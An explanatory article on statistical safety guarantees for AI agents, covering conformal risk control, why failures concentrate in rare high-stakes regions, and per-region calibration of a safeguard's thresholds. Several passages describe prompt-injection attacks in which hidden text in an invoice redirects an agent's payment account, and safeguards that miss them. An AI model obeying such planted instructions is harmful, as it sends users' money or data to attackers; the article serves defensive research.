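# Identifying high-stakes situations in advance for conditional safety guarantees

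## What does a guarantee for named regions promise?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user in other software, such as reading mail, filling in forms, changing settings and paying bills. Some of these actions do lasting damage when they go wrong. A developer who cannot rule out mistakes can still try to limit how often they happen. A statistical safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the agent's failure rate stays at or below a risk budget, α, that the developer chose beforehand.

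A marginal guarantee limits the failure rate averaged over everything the agent does, while a conditional guarantee limits it separately within each of several regions. A region is a set of inputs defined by a rule, such as all payments to new recipients. An input is everything the agent or its safeguard can observe when deciding, including the proposed action. The difference between the guarantees matters most in high-stakes situations, where a mistake would cause severe or irreversible harm. These situations often make up a small part of an agent's work, so the average failure rate can be low even if the agent fails in all of them.

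### An agent that acts or defers

Both kinds of guarantee need an agent that can decline to act. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) describes one for mobile phones. A model that reads the screen proposes one step at a time, such as a tap or a swipe. Before the phone executes the step, a separate model called the Guardian gives it a risk score s between 0 and 1. If s is at or below a threshold τ, the step goes ahead. Otherwise the agent defers, and a third model recommends asking the user to confirm, reconsidering the step or abandoning it. The Guardian's score depends on the step as well as the screen, because the same screen can contain a harmless "Cancel" button and a button that sends money irreversibly. When Feng and colleagues removed the proposed step from the Guardian's input, the trade-off between autonomy and interruption got worse at every threshold they tried.

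A higher threshold lets the agent act more often, with fewer interruptions for the user but more accidents. The developer cannot choose a threshold from the scores alone, because a score of 0.2 may not mean that harm follows in 20% of cases. The developer has to check the scores against cases with known outcomes.

### The calibration rule

Those cases form the calibration set: n past inputs, kept apart from the data that trained the Guardian, each with a label that records whether executing the action would have been harmful. For case i and threshold τ, the loss Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if the action was harmful and the agent would have executed it, and 0 otherwise. A deferred action therefore never counts as a failure. The rule that turns these losses into a threshold comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Take the largest τ for which

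(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In one set of tests, Feng and colleagues used 1,075 calibration cases and a budget of 5%. The rule allows at most 52 harmful executions in that calibration set, since 53/1,076 is just under 5% and 54/1,076 is just over. With a budget of 1% and 999 cases, it allows nine. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold can meet a 1% budget, even if the calibration set contains no failures, so the agent has to defer every time.

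The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the case the agent has not met yet. If the developer could add this future case, label included, to the calibration set, they could choose the largest threshold τ* at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The future case's expected loss at τ* would then also be at most α, provided it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Because the developer does not know its label, the rule uses the maximum loss, 1, which gives a threshold no higher than τ*. Lowering the threshold means the agent executes fewer actions, which cannot raise the loss, so the bound also holds at the threshold the agent uses. This last step requires a loss that never falls as τ rises. Without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show with a counterexample.

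The argument nowhere requires a good Guardian. A poor one makes the agent defer more often, but the bound still holds.

The argument does require exchangeability, which is why the future case could be any of the n + 1. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy the definition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Data from phones satisfies it less easily. Successive steps of one task depend on each other, so Feng and colleagues divide their calibration data by whole blocks of steps. Apps also change their layout, and users install different apps. If a fraudster starts targeting the agent after calibration, the assumption fails outright.

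Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is for an average over possible calibration sets as well as future cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested their rule on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a 10% budget for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was so close to the budget that many single splits exceeded it. For independent data and predictions that are simply right or wrong, the textbook gives the standard deviation of the realised error rate as about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). With a 1% budget and 999 calibration cases, that is 0.3 of a percentage point, so an agent with a true failure rate of 1.3% would not be very surprising.

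### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Write F for the event that the agent executes a harmful action, X for the input and G for a region. The calibration rule, applied to all cases together, gives a marginal guarantee:

P(F) ≤ α.

A conditional guarantee for named regions has the form

P(F | X ∈ G) ≤ α for every region G on the list,

and the budget may differ from region to region. In words, the marginal guarantee concerns an action drawn at random from all the agent's work, and the conditional guarantee concerns an action drawn at random from one part of it.

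*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect from a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if under-25s make up no more than 5% of patients and the ranges are right for more than 95% of older patients.

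An average can also improve while the agent behaves the same. On 150 tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote to contain dangers, their agent had a harm rate of 4.37%. When they added 150 harmless tasks and weighted both halves equally, the rate fell to 2.19%, though the agent was no safer on the dangerous tasks.

### How far failures can concentrate

A marginal guarantee does imply something about each region, and a short derivation shows how much. Let p be the region's share of all inputs, P(X ∈ G). Failures inside the region are some of the failures overall, so

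α ≥ P(F) ≥ P(F and X ∈ G) = p · P(F | X ∈ G).

Dividing by p gives P(F | X ∈ G) ≤ α/p. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when p is larger than α. The average alone gives no better bound, because all the failures may fall in G. For a marginal budget of 1%, the bound is as follows.

| Region's share of all inputs | Highest failure rate inside it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
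| 50% | 2% |
| 12% | about 8% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 100 of them are payments to new recipients. A marginal budget of 1% allows 100 expected failures, so the agent could send every one of those payments to the wrong account, do the other 9,900 actions perfectly and still be within its budget.

The calibration rule might not catch this. Suppose a calibration set of 10,000 cases has the same make-up, and 90 of its 100 payments are harmful and nothing else is. If the agent executes everything, the rule's left-hand side is 91/10,001, or about 0.9%, which is under the budget. The largest permitted threshold is therefore τ = 1, and the agent never defers.

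A 1% budget on the payment region allows one expected failure among the 100 payments. If the remaining 9,900 actions also get a 1% budget, the total is again 100 expected failures, but 99 of them are now outside the payments. One expected failure is an average, so a month can have more. If each payment fails independently with probability 1%, there is a 26% chance of two or more payment failures in the month.

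Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found the same dilution inside single actions. An agent that pays an invoice fills in several fields, including an amount and an account, and an attacker may hide text in the invoice to make the agent use a different account. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields in their data, so a 1% budget over all fields could permit a violation rate of roughly 8% in destination fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the text an agent reads, a safeguard with a 10% overall budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every destination field that had been attacked.

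Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a promise that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their loss averages over all proposed actions, including those the agent defers. If the agent defers half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it executes may be harmful.

An average guarantee alone can protect a region if the overall budget is tightened to α·p. Barber and colleagues prove that this works but consider it unsatisfactory because it requires too much caution outside the region. In the payments example, the overall budget would have to shrink from 1% to 0.01%, or one expected failure in 10,000 actions. The agent would then have to handle calendar entries and file renames with the caution that only payments need. A separate threshold for payments avoids this.

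### Stakes and the probability of error

The risk score doesn't identify high-stakes cases, because it estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, not how bad the harm would be. Suppose the Guardian gives a score of 0.10 to a message that may go to the wrong colleague, and 0.005 to a transfer of someone's savings. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent asks about the message but transfers the savings without asking, even if both scores are accurate. The loss in *CORA* is also either 0 or 1, so a misdirected message and an emptied account use up the same amount of the budget if both are labeled "harmful".

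A developer can weight the loss by stakes, since conformal risk control accepts any loss that has a finite maximum B and never increases with more caution. A failed payment might count as 100 and a misdirected message as 1. This weighting requires more calibration data, because the extra 1 in the calibration rule becomes B. With B = 100, the smallest workable calibration set for the same α grows from 99 cases to 9,999. The guarantee still applies only to the average loss, so avoiding many small harms can offset one large harm.

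Regions let the developer consider the stakes of an error separately from its likelihood. Payments to new recipients belong on the list because a mistake there would be costly, even if the agent almost never makes one. Rahman and colleagues follow this reasoning when they ask for tighter budgets on the account and credential fields than on the body of an email, which outside text may legitimately influence. A region where the agent often errs but does little damage may need no special budget.

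### Two conditions on a region

The developer must fix the region G before calibration. The conditional guarantee rests on the same argument as the marginal one, applied only to cases inside G, so the calibration cases in G must be exchangeable with the future cases in G. They are not exchangeable if the developer looks at the calibration failures first and then draws the boundary to enclose them or leave them out, because whether a calibration case falls inside G then depends partly on how it turned out, which is not true of future cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume in their textbook that the regions are chosen independently of the calibration data, or with the help of a separate, earlier data set. The developer also can't avoid naming regions by asking for protection in every possible one, because no useful guarantee of that kind is possible without further assumptions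 about the data.

Membership in a region must also be computable from the input, because the safeguard has to apply the right threshold at the moment of decision. Before the money leaves, software can check whether the recipient appears in the payment history. A region defined by whether the recipient is a fraudster would describe the danger better, but often nobody can establish that until later. Statistical theory does allow guarantees for groups that depend on the outcome, and the textbook proves one for prediction, where the method can test each possible answer against its own threshold. An agent that must either act or defer could imitate this only crudely, by calibrating a threshold on past payments known to have gone to fraudsters and applying it to every payment, because any of them might belong to the group. The guarantee would hold, but the agent would defer more honest payments.

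## Why must the regions be named in advance?

A list of regions takes work to write, and its author may forget something. A guarantee that held at every single input would make the list unnecessary. With F again standing for the execution of a harmful action, it would read

P(F | X = x) ≤ α for every input x.

A bound that held for each input separately would cover every region, including those nobody had thought of. But if it must hold for any data distribution, and inputs rarely repeat, only an agent that almost always defers can meet it.

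### From prediction sets to agents

Statisticians proved this for prediction sets. A prediction-set method takes past cases and a new input, and returns a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The set is usually an interval when the outcome is a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, and it contains some of the possible labels when the outcome is a label.

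An agent that acts or defers fits this description if each outcome is labeled either "harmless" or "harmful". Executing an action amounts to returning the set {harmless}, and deferring amounts to returning {harmless, harmful}. The set misses the true label only when the agent executes a harmful action. Theorems about sets of labels therefore apply directly to agents. Theorems about the length of intervals need more care, but an agent that always defers is the counterpart of an infinitely long interval, since neither excludes any outcome.

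### Why a guarantee at every input is impossible

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, worked out the consequences of requiring coverage at every input from a method that learns from a finite number of past cases and has to work for every distribution. Vovk proves that such a method returns an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has probability zero, as every individual input on a continuous scale does. If the method predicts a set of labels instead, he proves that the set at these inputs includes each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. An agent with a 1% allowed error rate must therefore keep "harmful" in the set, and so defer, at least 99% of the time.

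Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which runs as follows for an agent. Let x be any input that has probability zero under the true distribution. Suppose a second distribution is identical except that, in one case in a million, the input is x and the action is harmful. The action at x is always harmful under this second distribution, so an agent that keeps the guarantee can execute it with probability at most α. But a calibration set of 1,000 cases would contain x with probability at most 0.1%. If it doesn't contain x, the developer sees the same data as under the first distribution, and the agent behaves in the same way. The agent can therefore execute the action at x with probability at most α + 0.1% under the first distribution too. The same argument works for any frequency below one in a million, and the extra 0.1% shrinks towards zero with the frequency, so the probability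 is at most α.

The proof rules out a method that is cautious under strange distributions and relaxed under ordinary ones, because it holds however ordinary the true distribution is. The agent has to defer even if its calibration set contains no harmful actions.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same limit from the classical theory of statistical tests. When the space of possible outcomes has a finite size, a prediction set that meets the guarantee at every input is, on average, at least as large as one that contains every outcome with probability 1 − α and is empty otherwise. With α = 0.01, the corresponding agent ignores its input and its data, defers 99% of the time and executes whatever it has proposed in the remaining 1%. This agent satisfies the guarantee at every input, and no agent that satisfies it can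 act more often.

The theorem doesn't imply that a real agent fails somewhere. A Guardian with accurate scores might keep the failure rate below 1% at every input, but the developer could not prove this from calibration data alone.

### Inputs that come back

The impossibility does not apply to inputs with positive probability. Vovk notes that if a particular input recurs often enough, a method can calibrate on past cases of that input alone. An agent's inputs are finite pieces of text or images, so in principle each of them could have positive probability. For example, an app's login page may well appear thousands of times in the same form.

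A payment screen that shows a date, a balance, a recipient and an amount hardly ever repeats exactly. With a 1% budget, the developer would need at least 99 calibration cases with exactly that screen and that proposed step. The proof also holds in a slightly weaker form for inputs that can repeat. Suppose an input has probability q in one distribution, and a second distribution is the same except that the action at that input is always harmful. The n calibration cases include the input with probability at most n·q, so the agent can execute the action there with probability at most α + n·q. With a 1% budget, 1,000 cases and an input that turns up once in a million, this bound is 1.1%. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) gives a general version of the result, in which conditional coverage remains unattainable if the distribution of inputs is spread out enough on a scale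 of 1/n.

### Protecting every region above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues therefore asked for less. They fixed a minimum share δ and required the guarantee only for regions that make up at least that share of all inputs:

P(F | X ∈ G) ≤ α for every region G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ.

This would still make a list unnecessary. With δ = 0.1%, the agent would protect payments to new recipients even if the developer forgot about them, as long as such payments made up at least one action in a thousand.

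A marginal budget of αδ is enough to achieve this. Dividing the budget by a region's share p, as before, gives a limit of αδ/p, which is at most α whenever p ≥ δ. The argument doesn't depend on which region is chosen, so it covers all regions with p ≥ δ at once.

The difficulty is that the budget is small. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 it is 0.005, so a prediction method must cover the truth in 99.5% of cases overall to guarantee 95% coverage in each region. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 it is 0.00001, which requires 99.999% coverage overall. The last column gives the minimum number of calibration cases the agent needs to act at all.

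| Budget in each region (α) | Smallest protected share (δ) | Marginal budget (αδ) | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99,999 |

Even with 99,999 calibration cases, the rule allows none of the harmful actions among them to be executed, so the threshold must be below the Guardian's score for each one. A single harmful action with a very low score could make the agent defer almost everything. A developer who names the region needs only 99 cases inside it for the same 1% budget. They can find these cases in the agent's logs and label only those, instead of labeling 100,000 randomly chosen cases.

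Barber and colleagues then prove that no method does essentially better than the tightened marginal budget. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length of an interval with marginal coverage 1 − t, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no single input has positive probability, any method that protects all regions of share δ has an expected length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

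The number c accounts for partial use of the coin. At c = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), the length under the tightened marginal budget, and at c = 0 it is the length under the pure coin flip. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the minimum for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 is at c = 1, where the length is about 5.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary 95% interval. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the lengths are about 8.8 and 5.2. These increases are moderate because normal distributions have few extreme outcomes. With more of them, the intervals would have to grow much further. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) calls protection for all regions of share δ a "trivial corollary" of marginal methods.

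A lemma in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that a method that protects every region of share δ must also protect every group of cases of that share, even one whose membership depends on the outcome. Suppose that harmful proposals make up less than δ of all an agent's proposals. Some group of share exactly δ then contains all of them, plus enough harmless ones to fill it. Every failure lies in this group, so its failure rate is P(F)/δ. The lemma limits this rate to α, so P(F) ≤ αδ. When harm is this rare, an agent that protects every region of share δ must therefore meet the tightened marginal budget, whatever method it uses. If harmful proposals are more common than δ, the coin allows a slightly higher failure rate.

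The proof of the lemma also shows why a guarantee for every region is so demanding. Suppose we draw a billion cases from the true distribution and treat this pool as the whole distribution. No two inputs in the pool are the same, so a region can consist of exactly those inputs whose actions turned out to be harmful. A guarantee for every region must cover this one. Yet 1,000 calibration cases and one future case drawn from the pool look like draws from the true distribution unless some case comes up twice, which has a probability of about 0.05%. The guarantee therefore has to cover regions that someone could define only after seeing the failures.

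### How a restricted class helps

Useful guarantees become possible again once the developer limits which regions count. The simplest restriction is a fixed list of regions. A looser restriction allows any region of a given form, such as all payments between a lower and an upper amount. The developer fixes the form in advance but leaves the amounts open.

The penalty depends on how flexibly the class can separate cases, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every subset, it has a region that contains that subset and none of the other inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, ranges of payment amounts can shatter the set of £20 and £50, because there are ranges that contain both amounts, neither, only £20, or only £50. They cannot shatter three amounts, because any range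 that contains the smallest and the largest also contains the one in between, so their VC dimension is 2. A list of K regions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, because shattering m inputs takes 2ᵐ different regions, so 1,000 named regions have a VC dimension of at most 9.

Barber and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. They construct a method that keeps the guarantee for any class, by using the most cautious setting among all regions that contain the input. If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²n, this method needs hardly more caution than it would if the developer knew the true distribution. The discrepancy in α is of the order

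√(VC · log²n / (δn)),

so a class with twice the VC dimension needs a little more than twice as many calibration cases for the same precision, and so does a minimum share half as large. The constants in the theorem are unspecified, which means that a developer can't use it to calculate a sample size.

At the other extreme, a class with a VC dimension of 2n + 2 or more, where n is the number of calibration cases, is no easier to protect than the class of all regions. This second theorem applies to guarantees that must hold for all exchangeable data, and it requires the class to shatter almost every set of 2n + 2 inputs, whereas the ordinary definition of VC dimension requires only one such set. Quite simple regions can meet this condition. Suppose a model represents each input by 4,096 numbers, and a region is any set of inputs that a linear rule can pick out by comparing a weighted sum of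 those numbers with a cutoff. This class has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 2,000 calibration cases the threshold is 4,002, so a promise for every linear region would be as hard to keep as a promise for all regions. A single linear rule chosen beforehand would be an ordinary named region. Neither theorem gives an answer for the wide range of classes between the two bounds.

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly with the length of a finite list. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, give a bound for K groups that may overlap. With probability at least 1 − η over the data, the failure rate in every group exceeds its target by no more than a term of the order √(log(K/η)/m), where m is the number of cases in the group. If η is 5%, going from 10 groups to 1,000 takes roughly twice as many cases per group to keep this term the same size.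 A long list is therefore practical if each group has enough cases. The bound also holds for all K groups at once, so a developer may study the results before deciding which group to worry about, as long as that group was already on the list.

### Could smoothness replace the list?

All these theorems are distribution-free, meaning that the method has to work for any distribution. One objection is that real distributions are less extreme than the one in the impossibility proof, which relies on a spike in risk at a single input. If risk changes gradually from one input to the next, safe cases nearby are evidence about an unseen input.

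The impossibility disappears under strong enough assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the input plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, the standard prediction interval has exactly the promised coverage at every input. Lei and Wasserman assume much less. They divide the inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage within each cell for any distribution. Under regularity conditions on the distribution, coverage at individual inputs approaches 1 − α as the data grow and the cells shrink. For any fixed amount of data, though, the assumption-free guarantee holds only for cells, which are regions the method has to define.

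For an agent, let h(x) be the probability that the proposed action is harmful at input x. Smoothness would mean that

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for some distance d between inputs and some constant L. If the average risk in a cell of diameter r is at most 1%, no input in the cell can then have a risk above 1% + L·r. For some features this is believable. A payment of £50 to a given recipient is probably about as risky as a payment of £51.

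For most of what an agent sees, the problem is how to measure distance, because inputs that are close as images and as text can have very different consequences. Two payment screens can differ in one digit of the account number, and one pays the landlord while the other pays a stranger. An attacker who hides a sentence in a long invoice also changes very little of the input, and has every reason to look for small changes with large effects.

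To choose a distance measure that places known and unknown recipients far apart, a developer has to know that the recipient matters, which is also what they would need to know to name the region. Both the distance measure and a list of named regions would omit any danger the developer had not thought of.

The number of cells also grows quickly. If ten numbers describe an input and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are ten billion cells, and each needs its own 99 calibration cases for a 1% budget. Most of these cells would never occur in practice, but the rare ones that do would have too few cases, so the agent would have to defer in them.

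The developer also cannot confirm smoothness from the calibration set. Data from a distribution with a narrow spike look the same as data from a smooth one unless the sample happens to include points from the spike. A guarantee that assumes smoothness is therefore only as reliable as the developer's reasons for believing the distribution is smooth.

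## How is a guarantee attached to named regions?

The simplest method runs the calibration rule once for each region. A developer might divide all inputs into non-overlapping regions, such as payments to new recipients, other payments, outgoing messages and everything else. The developer then divides the calibration cases the same way, chooses a budget for each region and calibrates that region's threshold on the m cases that fall in it.

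Before each action, the safeguard identifies the input's region and compares the risk score with that region's threshold. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration.

In the earlier calibration set of 10,000 cases, 90 of the 100 payments to new recipients are harmful and nothing else is. With a single 1% budget for all actions, the agent never defers. If these payments have their own 1% budget, the rule allows no harmful executions among them, because zero gives 1/101, just under 1%, while one gives 2/101, almost 2%. The payment threshold must therefore be below the scores of all 90 harmful payments. The other 9,900 actions keep a threshold of 1, so the agent becomes more cautious only about these payments.

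Each region needs enough calibration cases of its own. With m cases, the lowest budget a region can have is 1/(m + 1), so a 5% budget needs 19 cases and a 1% budget needs 99. With fewer cases, the agent has to defer throughout the region unless the developer finds more cases, accepts a higher budget or merges the region with another. A region with barely enough cases also gets an imprecise threshold. With 99 cases and a 1% budget, the standard deviation of the realised failure rate can be about one percentage point, as large as the budget.

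### Regions that overlap

Many natural regions overlap. For example, a £2,000 payment to a new supplier is both a large payment and a payment to a new recipient. The developer could split payments into four cells (new and large, new and small, known and large, known and small) and calibrate each separately. But ten overlapping regions can produce 1,024 cells, which would need more than 100,000 calibration cases in total for a 1% budget.

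Barber and colleagues' method avoids the cells by applying the lowest threshold among the regions that contain the input, but it defers more often. For example, if large payments are dangerous mainly when the recipient is new, the agent will still treat a large payment to a known recipient, such as the landlord, as if it were equally dangerous.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids most of this excess by fitting all the regions together. Its method is for prediction sets, but it carries over to an agent that acts or defers. The adapted method assigns each calibration case a number R, equal to 1 − s if the action was harmful and 0 if it was harmless, where s is the Guardian's risk score. R is large when a harmful action received a low risk score. The method then fits a cutoff g(x), the sum of contributions b(G) from all the named regions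 G that contain x. The agent executes an action only if 1 − s is above g(x).

Suppose the fitted risk threshold is 0.50 for ordinary actions, with reductions of 0.30 for a new recipient and 0.10 for a large amount. The threshold is then 0.40 for a large payment to a known recipient and 0.10 for a large payment to a new one.

The contributions come from quantile regression, which minimises the total of the following penalty over all cases:

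(1 − α)(R − g(x)) if R is at or above the cutoff,

α(g(x) − R) if R is below it.

With α = 1%, the penalty per unit of distance is 99 times as large for a case above the cutoff as for a case below it. Raising one region's contribution slightly raises the cutoff only for cases in that region. For each unit the cutoff rises, the penalty falls by 1 − α for each case above it and rises by α for each case below. These effects cancel when a share α of the region's cases lies above the cutoff. At the minimum total penalty, they must cancel for every region, because each region's contribution can be adjusted separately. Apart from cases exactly on the cutoff, the share above it is therefore α in every named region, even when regions overlap.

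To turn this into a guarantee, the agent has to include the future case in the fit, even though its label is unknown. It can add the case as if the action were harmful, refit, and execute the action only if 1 − s is still above the cutoff. Executing a harmless action is not a failure, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful ones. If the action is harmful, the fit has treated it exactly like the calibration cases, so within each region it is no more likely than they are to lie above the cutoff.

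For prediction sets, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage in each named region is at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution. If the scores vary continuously, coverage is also at most

1 − α + K / ((n + 1) · p),

where K is the number of regions and p is the region's share of all inputs. With ten regions and 9,999 calibration cases, the excess is at most one percentage point in a region that makes up 10% of inputs, but it may reach ten points in a region that makes up 1%. A randomised version settles the cases on the cutoff by chance and has a coverage of exactly 1 − α in every region. In one simulation the regions were all 55 intervals between multiples of 0.5 from 0 to 5, and the method met its 90% target in each of them.

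An agent needs only the lower bound on coverage, which limits its failure rate to α in each region. The published method uses the same α for all regions, whereas Mondrian calibration allows a lower α for payments than for messages. A developer who wants different values of α can run the fit once for each value and execute an action only if the fits for all the regions it belongs to permit it.

A guarantee for two regions does not extend to their overlap. Suppose the regions are large payments and payments to new recipients, and large payments to new recipients make up a tenth of each. A 1% limit on the failure rate in each region still permits a 10% failure rate in the overlap, because every failure could fall there. To cover the overlap, the developer has to name it as a separate region, which then needs enough cases of its own.

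### When the mix of cases changes

Budgets for regions also protect against distribution shifts that change how often each region occurs. Suppose a firm takes on many suppliers, and payments to new recipients grow from 1% of the agent's actions to 10%. An agent that got all these payments wrong and nothing else would have met a 1% marginal budget before the change, but its failure rate would be 10% afterwards.

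If the failure rate is at most 1% in each of several disjoint regions, the overall failure rate is also at most 1% for any new mix of those regions. If q(G) is the new share of region G, the overall rate is the sum of q(G) · P(F | X ∈ G), which is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most 1%.

Gibbs and colleagues prove the same for overlapping regions. Let f(x) be a sum of fixed weights, one for each named region that contains x, such that f is never negative. If the future distribution multiplies each input's old probability by f(x), up to a constant, coverage is still at least 1 − α. This is because the balance holds separately for each region's cases, and therefore for any weighted sum of them. One fit covers all such shifts, so the developer does not have to predict which will happen.

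Feng and colleagues handle such changes differently in CORA, their safeguard for phone agents. They estimate how often each app appears in deployment, divide that by its frequency in the calibration set, and weight the app's calibration cases by this ratio, within fixed limits. This needs no new labels, but it corrects for only one estimated mix of apps, so the developer has to recalculate the weights when users' habits change. Separate budgets for each app would avoid estimating the mix but would need more calibration cases for the rarer apps.

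Neither approach covers a change inside a region. If fraudsters start to target the agent, a larger share of payments to new recipients will be harmful, and the old threshold may be too high. Rahman and colleagues give the standard bound. The failure rate in the region is at most α plus the total variation distance between the region's old and new distributions, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ. With a distance of 0.05, a 1% limit becomes 6%. The bound helps only if somebody knows the distance or an upper limit on it, which is difficult when an adversary causes the change.

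Adding more adjustable terms to the cutoff covers more shifts, but with n + 1 or more terms, the fit can pass through every case, including the future one. The method then returns every possible outcome, and an agent would always defer. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalize complicated cutoffs when they extend the method to large families of smooth reweightings. With this penalty, coverage no longer reaches 1 − α for every shift, but they can estimate the shortfall for a given shift.

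### Fitting the cutoff once

Refitting the regression before every action is slow. Fitting the cutoff once, on the calibration set alone, is faster, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues this method fell noticeably short of its target when there was one adjustable term for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

Two analyses from 2025 show how quickly the shortfall shrinks as data accumulate. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, bound the error of a single fit by a term of the order 1/√m, where m is the average number of cases per region. The earlier bound was of the order 1/m^(1/4). Under the old bound, halving the error took sixteen times as much data, and under the new one it takes four times as much. No method can improve on the new rate in general. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, reaches a nearly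 identical conclusion and shows how the error depends on the budget and on the region's share p. Its main term is of the order

√(α · K · log n / (p · n)).

A region one hundredth as common as another has ten times the error. Doubling the number of regions roughly doubles the data required, which is faster growth than Deng and colleagues found for a different method. The constants are again unspecified. But these bounds hold with high probability for the calibration set the developer has, while Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets.

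Bairaktari and colleagues also tested a single fit on a detector of toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups. It came closest to its target in the average group when there were more than 500 calibration cases per group. With 250 cases, a simpler method that calibrated only by label did better.

### Budgets for the fields of a tool call

Rahman and colleagues apply Mondrian calibration to AI agents. When an agent uses a tool, such as an email program or a bank's payment service, it produces a structured call with an operation and several named arguments, or fields. They give each field a role. A *target* field determines where the action goes, such as the recipient of an email or the account in a payment. A *credential* field determines what authority the call uses, a *command* field determines what it runs, and a *content* field holds text such as an email's body. Two further roles, *selector*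 and *control*, cover arguments in one of the benchmarks. Each role is a region, and the units in it are individual fields.

A field is violated if outside text, such as an attacker's hidden instruction, changes its value against the user's intent. A failure occurs when the safeguard lets a violated field through.

The safeguard scores each field by comparing its value with two texts. It measures how similar the value is to the untrusted material, subtracts its similarity to the user's own request and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. An account number that appears in an invoice but not in the request therefore scores high. The algorithm then works as follows:

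1. The developer collects recorded calls, some under attack and some not, labels each field as violated or not, and sets a budget for each role.
2. For each role with m fields, the algorithm checks whether 1/(m + 1) is within the budget. If it is, the role keeps its own region. If not, its fields join a pool of high-risk roles.
3. The calibration rule produces one threshold for each remaining region.
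4. In use, the safeguard lets a field through if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it restores a trusted value if it has one, and if not it blocks the call or asks a human.

Because a role belongs to the field rather than to the value the agent puts there, a safeguard that knows the roles can apply the right threshold before the call runs. When Rahman and colleagues assigned 10% of roles wrongly, the safeguard allowed violations in 1.9% of target fields. When they assigned 30% wrongly, it allowed violations in 4.5%.

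The paper also proves that no method based on average loss could replace the roles. The proof uses two distributions with the same scores and the same average loss per call. In the first, every violation is in a content field, and in the second, every violation is in a target field. A safeguard that learns only from scores and average losses must behave identically in both. To limit target failures to α in the second, it has to keep the average loss down to α times the share of target fields. It must then be just as strict in the first, where nobody attacks a target.

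### Rare roles

The calibration sets contained between 145 and 531 target fields, depending on the agent's model. The floors were therefore between 0.2% and 0.7%, low enough for a 1% budget. Credentials were rarer, with 0 to 22 fields in a calibration set. Their average floor ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, so they were pooled with targets and commands. The pool had floors between 0.14% and 0.49%.

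Pooling makes a 1% guarantee possible, but only for the pool as a whole. For GPT-4o, a floor of 0.20% implies about 500 pooled fields, of which at most 22 were credentials. At that share, the pool's failure rate could stay within 1% even if more than a fifth of credentials failed. Rahman and colleagues observed no credential failures and say that this is an empirical result without an individual guarantee.

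They also offer a stricter certificate, which needs more data. Under it, all regions meet their budgets simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the calibration set. If a region's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent cases is 0.99 to the power m. This first drops below 5% at m = 299, so a 1% budget needs at least 299 cases. All six models together supplied about 91 credential fields, enough for a budget of roughly 3%. With several regions, the permitted 5% chance of error must be divided among them, and for three regions the minimum for a 1% budget rises to 408 cases each.

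These counts assume the fields are independent. An email to five people contains five target fields that may all be right or wrong together, so counting them separately can overstate the evidence. When this happens often, the paper recommends using one field per role from each task, or the worst one. Its main results count every field.

### Results on recorded attacks

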